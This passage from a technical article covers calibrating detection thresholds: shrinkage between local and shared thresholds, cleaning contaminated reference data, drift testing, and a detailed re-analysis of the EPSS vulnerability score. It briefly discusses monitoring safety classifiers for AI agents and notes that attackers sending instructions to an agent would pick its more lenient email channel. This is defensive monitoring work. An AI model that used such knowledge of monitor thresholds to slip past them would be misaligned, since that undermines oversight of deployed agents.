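threshold = *w* × local threshold + (1 − *w*) × shared threshold, where *w* = *n*/(*n* + *λ*)

Here *n* is the number of local cases, and *λ* is the number of cases at which the local and shared thresholds have equal weight. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) uses *λ* = 50 for groups in survey data, and *SKILL.nb* (2026) applies the same kind of weighting to thresholds in AI agents' workflows. With *λ* = 50, a domain with 50 cases, a local threshold of 0.8 and a shared threshold of 0.6 would use 0.7. With 450 cases, it would use 0.78.

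A *λ* of 50 would be too low for strict false-positive limits. Even a threshold set at the highest of 50 harmless scores has an expected false-positive rate of about 2%, so 50 cases give little information about where a 1% threshold belongs. A blended threshold also has no statistical guarantee of its own, so the test on later cases is essential.

### Keeping undetected attacks out of the harmless data

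Undetected attacks in the data used to set a threshold make the threshold too strict, and an attacker who knows when a team is collecting that data could plant some.

Deleting all the highest-scoring cases removes unusual harmless cases along with the attacks, and those harmless cases determine the false-positive rate. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) recommends having a person check the highest-scoring cases and removing only the confirmed attacks. It compares the options on six image datasets in which a known share of the supposedly normal images didn't belong. The table shows the average false-positive rate when the target was 1%.

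| Share of hidden outliers | Nothing removed | Same share of top scores deleted unchecked | Top 50 checked, outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

With 3% hidden outliers, checking 50 images raised detection by 52% compared with removing nothing. Removing every outlier would have raised it by 55%. Labelling 50 randomly chosen images and using only the clean ones was useless at this target, because 50 images are too few to set a 1% threshold.

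The theory behind the method requires the number of checked cases to be at most the false-positive limit multiplied by one more than the number of cases in the dataset. For 50 checks and a 1% limit, the dataset must contain at least 4,999 cases, although the method also worked in some experiments that broke this condition. The method depends on reviewers recognising the attacks they check. Attacks with low scores will stay in the data, but they have little effect on a threshold near the top of the range.

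### Telling drift from chance

Sampling error alone can look like drift. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports a test that aimed for 5% false positives on 20 random splits of the same data, each with 200 cases for setting the threshold and 800 for testing it. The measured rates ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%, even though the underlying data had not changed.

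To judge whether a new rate differs from the intended one by more than chance, a team can use an approximate standard error:

standard error = √(*f*(1 − *f*) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*))

Here *f* is the intended false-positive rate, *n* is the number of harmless cases used to set the threshold, and *m* is the number of new harmless cases. For the watermarking experiment, the formula gives 1.7 percentage points, close to the observed standard deviation of 1.8. For a 1% threshold set on 2,000 cases and checked on 5,000 new ones, it gives 0.26 points, so a measured false-positive rate between about 0.5% and 1.5% is consistent with no change.

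Counting false alarms requires someone to check the flags. The share of all cases flagged is available immediately because it needs no labels, but it rises with attacks as well as false alarms. If it jumps, the team should label a random sample of recent cases before changing the threshold. Otherwise, the team may raise the threshold during an attack.

Frequent drift checks produce false warnings. A daily test with a 5% chance of a false warning has a 79% chance of at least one in 30 days if the tests are independent. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) ran several common tests on 30 days of data with no drift, and some gave warnings on multiple days. One popular measure, the population stability index, gave false warnings nearly every day when there were fewer than 200 cases a day. Another test, MMD, gave few false warnings but also almost never detected a large change, so a lack of warnings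 doesn't prove that traffic is stable.

One remedy is a Bonferroni correction for the number of planned checks. Another is a betting test, which *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses to monitor safety classifiers. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the traffic has changed, at odds that would be fair if it hasn't. If the traffic hasn't changed, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team checks it, so reaching 20 triggers the warning. In simulations in *What Changed?* (2026), a test of this kind gave no false warnings but took 20% longer to detect real changes. That delay is usually acceptable for a scheduled review, but less so if a sudden change could overwhelm reviewers within hours.

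### One global threshold or many local ones

A single threshold is easy to explain and audit, and makes results comparable across products. It also prevents a team from quietly weakening protection for one demanding customer. If the score is calibrated and error costs are the same in every domain, a single threshold is also the best choice, because the cost formula gives the same number for each. False-positive rates will still differ between domains, but every flag will be worth raising.

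Local thresholds make more sense when the limit is on false alarms or reviewers' time. Suppose two equally busy products share a threshold that flags 0.2% of harmless cases in the first and 1.8% in the second. The average meets a 1% limit, but the second product's reviewers get nine times as many false alarms as the first's.

Separate thresholds require more data and create more ways to go wrong. With 50 domains, meeting a 1% limit with 95% confidence in each takes at least 299 harmless cases per domain, or about 15,000 in total, and two or three of the thresholds could still exceed it. Attackers may also be able to choose their domain. If an agent takes instructions by both email and chat, and the email threshold is more lenient, attackers will use email.

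*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method that could combine the two approaches. It converts raw scores to a scale on which each value corresponds to a fixed false-positive rate. A threshold of 0.3 always means a rate of 1%, and 0.5 means 0.1%. After each retraining, the team refits the conversion on harmless cases, so users can keep their thresholds. On 139,315 legitimate credit card transactions, the thresholds for 1% and 0.1% produced false-positive rates of 1.02% and 0.10%. The result for 0.01% is less trustworthy because Berlin reports a tie among the top scores that would rule out any rate between zero and 0.04% on the fitting data.

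Berlin designed the method for successive versions of a model, but a team could also use it to fit a separate conversion for each domain. Everyone would then see one threshold, and auditors could check the conversions behind it. This would not reduce the data required, and Berlin estimates that getting within 25% of a 0.1% false-positive target takes 64,000 harmless cases. Detection rates could still differ widely between domains at the same false-positive rate, so each domain would need its own test on attacks.

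Most teams should start with one rule and one shared threshold. A domain should get its own threshold when the shared one misses the target there by more than chance can explain and the domain has enough cases to set and test a replacement. If it has too few, pooling it with similar domains is safer than tuning on its cases alone.

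## A worked check of a published score: the Exploit Prediction Scoring System

EPSS gives every known software vulnerability a daily probability that someone will try to exploit it within the next 30 days. Its developers published enough figures for version 3 to check its separation, calibration and thresholds. Version 3's thresholds are out of date, because version 4 replaced it in March 2025 and version 5 followed in June 2026. The same checks apply to any version.

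### The version 3 test

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes a model applied to 192,035 published vulnerabilities. The model uses 1,477 features of each vulnerability, such as its age, its vendor, the wording of its description and whether exploit code is public. The exploitation labels came from four organisations that run intrusion detectors and decoy machines around the world. A vulnerability counted as exploited if any of these sensors recorded an attempt to exploit it, even if the attempt failed or the target didn't have the flaw.

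Jacobs and colleagues tested the model on exploitation attempts made after its training period. They trained the final model on data from November 2021 to October 2022, scored every vulnerability as it stood on 1 December 2022, and counted the attempts up to 30 December. They had chosen the model's settings on an earlier split that ended in December 2021.

The test covers only one month. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) found that most exploitation seen in any month involves vulnerabilities that attackers had already exploited. Much of the test therefore measures whether known attacks continue, so good results on all vulnerabilities are weaker evidence that EPSS can predict first attacks.

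### Separation

Jacobs and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve. An uninformative score's area equals the base rate, so the first step is to find that rate. The paper's figures for a threshold of 0.36 are enough to calculate it. At that threshold EPSS flags 3.5% of vulnerabilities with a precision of 78.5% and a detection rate of 67.8%:

base rate = share flagged × precision / detection rate = 0.035 × 0.785 / 0.678 ≈ 0.041

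This agrees with another figure in the paper, that almost 8,000 of the 192,035 vulnerabilities had exploitation activity that December.

| Score | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|
| EPSS version 3 | 0.78 |
| EPSS version 2 | 0.43 |
| EPSS version 1 | 0.30 |
| CVSS severity | 0.05 |
| No information | 0.04 |

Version 3 separates the two groups well, even at the strict threshold of 0.36, where its false-positive rate is about 0.8%. CVSS does little better than chance, which is unsurprising because it measures severity. Of the vulnerabilities with a severity of 9.7 or higher, 6.5% had exploitation activity in the following 30 days.

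The comparisons between versions are less reliable than version 3's own result. The developers added new sources of exploitation data for version 3, and the test appears to use the enlarged set of labels for every version. Version 2 may therefore have scored lower because it missed activity it was not trained to predict. Version 1 had a different target, which was exploitation within a year of publication.

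The CVSS figures also don't fit the 4.1% base rate. At a severity threshold of 9.7, CVSS flags 13.7% of vulnerabilities with 6.5% precision and 32.3% detection, which implies a base rate of 2.8%. Rounding can't explain the difference, so the CVSS results probably come from a different set of vulnerabilities. An area of 0.05 is poor against either base rate, but exact workload comparisons between EPSS and CVSS may be unreliable.

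### The Brier score

Jacobs and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.0162 and call it "objectively very low (good)". The score alone doesn't justify that description, because predicting zero for every vulnerability would score 0.041. Predicting the base rate of 0.041 for every vulnerability would score 0.041 × 0.959 = 0.039, so the skill score relative to that baseline is 1 − 0.0162/0.039, or about 0.58.

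A skill of 0.58 is good for an event this rare. But the paper is wrong to describe a Brier score of 0 as perfect calibration and 1 as a complete lack of it. Scorer A is perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score is 0.0196.

The paper's calibration plot is better evidence, and by eye it follows the diagonal closely. The results published for different thresholds allow a rough check of the plot. Besides 0.36, the paper gives results for a threshold of 0.088, which flags 7.3% of vulnerabilities and catches 82% of exploited ones, and for a lower threshold that flags about 15% and catches 90.4%. Subtracting each set of results from the next gives the share of exploited vulnerabilities in each band of scores.

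| EPSS score | Share of all vulnerabilities | Exploited within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 or higher | 3.5% | 78.5% |
| 0.088 to 0.36 | 3.8% | about 15% |
| From the 15% cut to 0.088 | 7.7% | about 4% |
| Below the 15% cut | 85% | about 0.5% |

For a calibrated score, the share of vulnerabilities exploited in each band must lie between the band's lowest and highest scores. The 15% in the second row does, and the other rows are plausible too. The bands are wide, so this check would catch only large errors. The table also supports the published Brier score. Scoring every vulnerability with its band's share would give a Brier score of about 0.018, slightly worse than the 0.0162 reported for the full score.

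### Three thresholds and their workloads

The table compares the three cuts. The precision at the 0.088 cut, the false-positive rates and the numbers missed follow from the published figures and the 4.1% base rate.

| | 0.36 | 0.088 | Top 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities flagged | 6,700 | 14,000 | 28,000 |
| Detection rate | 67.8% | 82% | 90.4% |
| Precision | 78.5% | about 45% | 24.1% |
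| False-positive rate | 0.8% | 4% | 12% |
| Exploited vulnerabilities missed | 2,500 | 1,400 | 750 |

Each threshold comes from a different rule. The 0.36 threshold maximises F1. Jacobs and colleagues chose 0.088 to match the detection rate of a common policy, patching everything with a CVSS severity of 7 or higher. That policy flags about 110,000 vulnerabilities. The third threshold is set to give a fixed workload of 15%. At that workload, a CVSS threshold of 9.1 catches 33.5% of exploited vulnerabilities.

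Which of the three thresholds is best depends on how a team weighs missed exploits against unnecessary patches. If the score is calibrated, 0.36 is right when missing an exploited vulnerability is 1.8 times as bad as an unnecessary patch, and 0.088 is right when it is about ten times as bad. Few security teams would accept the first ratio. Moving from a threshold of 0.088 to patching the top 15% would add about 14,000 patched vulnerabilities and cover about 650 more exploited ones.

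The number of vulnerabilities a company can fix may decide its threshold. Jacobs and colleagues cite research in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities a month and a quarter of companies fixed less than 6.6%. If a company's own vulnerabilities had the same mix of scores as the full list, the median company could just keep up with the top 15%, but a quarter of companies couldn't keep up with a threshold of 0.088. FIRST, which publishes EPSS, leaves the choice of threshold to users, as Risk Based Prioritization's *EPSS Thresholds* points out.

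#### Were the thresholds fixed in advance?

Jacobs and colleagues found the best-F1 thresholds using the same December 2022 outcomes on which they reported detection and precision, so those thresholds were not frozen before the test. The 0.088 threshold has the same problem, because matching a detection rate requires knowing which vulnerabilities attackers exploited. Only the top 15% cutoff could have been set on 1 December, because it depends only on the scores. The precision-recall area and the Brier score don't use a threshold, so this problem doesn't affect them.

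The bias from chance is probably small. With about 7,800 exploited vulnerabilities and 184,000 others, a useless score would have an expected best Youden index of only 0.007 under the earlier formula. Change over time is a larger concern, since a threshold that suited one December may not suit the following months.

Later figures suggest that the detection rate at a given threshold varies. UpGuard, a security company, cites an example from FIRST in which a threshold of 0.10 catches 63% of exploited vulnerabilities. The slightly higher threshold can't explain the drop from 82%, because in the 2022 test even 0.36 caught 67.8%. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) cites a result of 48.9% at exactly 0.088. These figures don't show that EPSS got worse, since the dates, versions or labels behind them may differ, but a team can't assume that its own results will match the paper's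 82%.

### Why a stored threshold doesn't survive an update

The threshold that maximizes F1 changed with every version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System that Jacobs and colleagues tested. Lipton and colleagues proved that, for calibrated scores, this threshold equals half the maximum F1, so comparing the two provides another check on calibration.

| EPSS version | Best F1 | Half of best F1 | Threshold found |
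|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.361 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.728 | 0.364 | 0.36 |

Version 3 fits almost exactly, but version 2 does not. The general form of the theorem, which also applies to uncalibrated scores, implies that vulnerabilities scoring near 0.16 in version 2 had about a 23% chance of exploitation. Version 2 therefore understated the risk near that score, as one would expect if the test labels included activity missing from its training data.

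Version 1 comes close, but this is probably a coincidence. It predicted exploitation over a year instead of 30 days, so its scores were never meant as probabilities of this outcome. The half-of-F1 rule tests calibration at a single point, so passing it is weaker evidence of calibration than a good calibration plot.

The rule also explains why a best-F1 threshold can't be carried over to a better model. A better model has a higher best F1, so its threshold rises even if both models are perfectly calibrated and the consequences of errors stay the same. A team that applied version 2's threshold of 0.16 to version 3 would have caught between 68% and 82% of exploited vulnerabilities, up from 45%, but its workload could have risen from 4% of all vulnerabilities to as much as 7.3%.

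A threshold based on costs should last longer, because a calibrated 5% means the same in every version as long as the predicted event stays the same. For EPSS, that event has changed. Version 4 added malware activity and detections on individual computers to the exploitation data, according to *Introducing EPSS v4* by Empirical Security, the company that now develops the score. In the company's *EPSS: Effort vs Coverage*, the curves linking threshold to workload for versions 3 and 4 cross at a probability of about 2.5%, so moving to version 4 increased the workload for thresholds on one side of that point and reduced it for thresholds on the other.

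Individual scores can also jump. On 15 June 2026, the day version 5 went live, one vulnerability's score rose from 0.09% to 0.69% (cvelogic, *CVE-2026-5613*) and another's fell from 0.52% to 0.23% (cvelogic, *CVE-2025-5813*). Both would have crossed a threshold of 0.5%. Some movement is normal. A study summarised in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) found that 677 scores changed on an average day. A team should therefore store the model version and date with every score, and recalculate its threshold and workload when the version changes.

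### What is known about version 5

Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* compares versions 4 and 5 on data from 4 May 2026. Version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, on a measure where a random guess scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. The announcement doesn't name the measure, but the description fits the area under the precision-recall curve, which would put the base rate at about 2.5%.

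The drop from version 3's 0.78 to version 5's 0.633 doesn't mean that EPSS has deteriorated, because the base rate was 4.1% in the earlier test and the labels have changed since. The comparison between versions 4 and 5 is fairer because both scored the same data, although it covers only one date and comes from a company that sells support for EPSS.

The company also says it improved the calibration, but the announcement gives no Brier score, calibration plot or recommended threshold. Version 5 may not have version 3's skill, because skill depends on the base rate. Version 3 had a Brier score of 0.0162 and a skill of 0.58. At a base rate of 2.5%, the reference Brier score is 0.024, so the same Brier score would give version 5 a skill of only about 0.34. Until someone publishes version 5's skill, a team that relies on the probabilities can download the daily scores, wait 30 days and run its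 own check, if it has a record of what attackers exploited.

EPSS's own record of exploitation is hard to get. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, tried to reproduce part of the version 3 results but had to use its own database of exploited vulnerabilities because the original labels weren't available. Outsiders can test whether EPSS predicts exploitation in some other record, but they can't easily check whether its scores are calibrated to the original one.

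### What the labels miss

The version 3 results cover only exploitation that the sensors detected. The sensors mostly recognise known attack patterns, so they miss attacks that have no signature. They also sit mainly at the edge of company networks and are poorly placed to detect attacks on medical devices, vehicles or industrial equipment. Cyentia Institute reports that by 2024 the sensors had recorded activity for only 705 of the 1,117 vulnerabilities (63%) in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

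A low score is therefore weak reassurance about equipment that the sensors rarely cover. Hellsten and colleagues, who studied a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network attacked in 2015, note that EPSS gives very low scores to vulnerabilities in substation equipment. They attribute this to the difficulty of making money from such attacks, but a state attacking a power grid has other motives.

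The labels also include harmless events, such as failed attempts and some probing by researchers. And an attempt somewhere in the world may never reach a particular company. The Cyentia Institute found that half of all exploited vulnerabilities were seen by no more than 0.02% of the organisations it could observe.

This affects a threshold based on costs. Suppose a breach costs 10,000 times as much as a patch, but exploitation seen somewhere leads to a breach at this company only once in 100 cases. Missing a vulnerability that is exploited somewhere then costs as much as 100 patches on average, not 10,000, so the threshold should be about 0.01 instead of 0.0001. The chance of a breach depends on whether attackers can reach the vulnerable system and how many target it, and EPSS cannot account for either at a given company.

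### Tests against a different record

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) were much less favourable in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, concluding that EPSS is unreliable as a standalone predictor. They compared EPSS, CVSS and two other scoring systems on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities from April to July 2024, and only five vulnerabilities appeared in the top 100 of all four. They also looked up monthly EPSS scores for all 1,226 vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue. Only 19.9% had scored 0.5 or higher before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no score at all before listing.

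The missing scores are a real limitation, since a team can't act on a probability that doesn't exist yet. The 19.9% is harder to interpret. Few teams would choose a threshold as strict as 0.5, and a calibrated score for a rare event will often be below 0.5 even when the event happens. Version 3's detection rate of 82% came from a threshold of 0.088. EPSS also predicts activity detected by its own sensors, not whether CISA will list a vulnerability.

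The analysis of the catalogue has no false-positive rate either, because it includes only exploited vulnerabilities. Koscinski and colleagues observe that CVSS gave exploited vulnerabilities high scores more consistently than EPSS did. Of the 13 exploited vulnerabilities among the 600 from Microsoft, 12 had a CVSS severity of at least 7, while nine had an EPSS score below 0.1 and three had no EPSS score. But CVSS also put more than half of the 600 in its top three bands, so a high CVSS score carried little information.

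*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing both scores at the same workload. Martinuz and Ceravolo took vulnerabilities published between March and December 2025, reconstructed each one's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, and removed those already in the KEV catalogue. They then selected the top 5% by each score, or 1,919 of 38,368. Over the next 180 days, CISA added 40 of the 38,368 to the catalogue. The EPSS selection included 16 of these and the CVSS selection included five. A random selection of the same size would have included two on average.

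CVSS did badly partly because it has few distinct values. Thousands of vulnerabilities shared a severity of 9.8, and a tie-breaking rule that favoured earlier publication decided which of them filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places. Even the best possible choice among them would have found only nine. A CVSS threshold of 9.8 would have doubled the workload to 3,984.

For vulnerabilities published in the first quarter of 2026, CVSS found four of 11 and EPSS found three. This reversal means little, because breaking ties differently could have given CVSS anywhere from one to five. The 11 cases are also too few for a precise estimate, and the exact 95% interval for three of 11 is 6% to 61%. Both periods used EPSS version 4, so neither tests the current model.

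The 40% that EPSS caught in the 2025 group is well below the 68% to 82% that version 3's original test implies for a 5% workload. The 2025 task was harder, since it covered only recent vulnerabilities that weren't yet in the catalogue, and the outcome was a KEV listing instead of sensor activity. A team that cares mainly about new threats should expect a figure closer to 40%. Adding CVSS wouldn't have helped much in 2025. The EPSS and CVSS lists together held 3,570 vulnerabilities, including 19 of the 40, while the top 10% by EPSS alone held 3,837, including 20.
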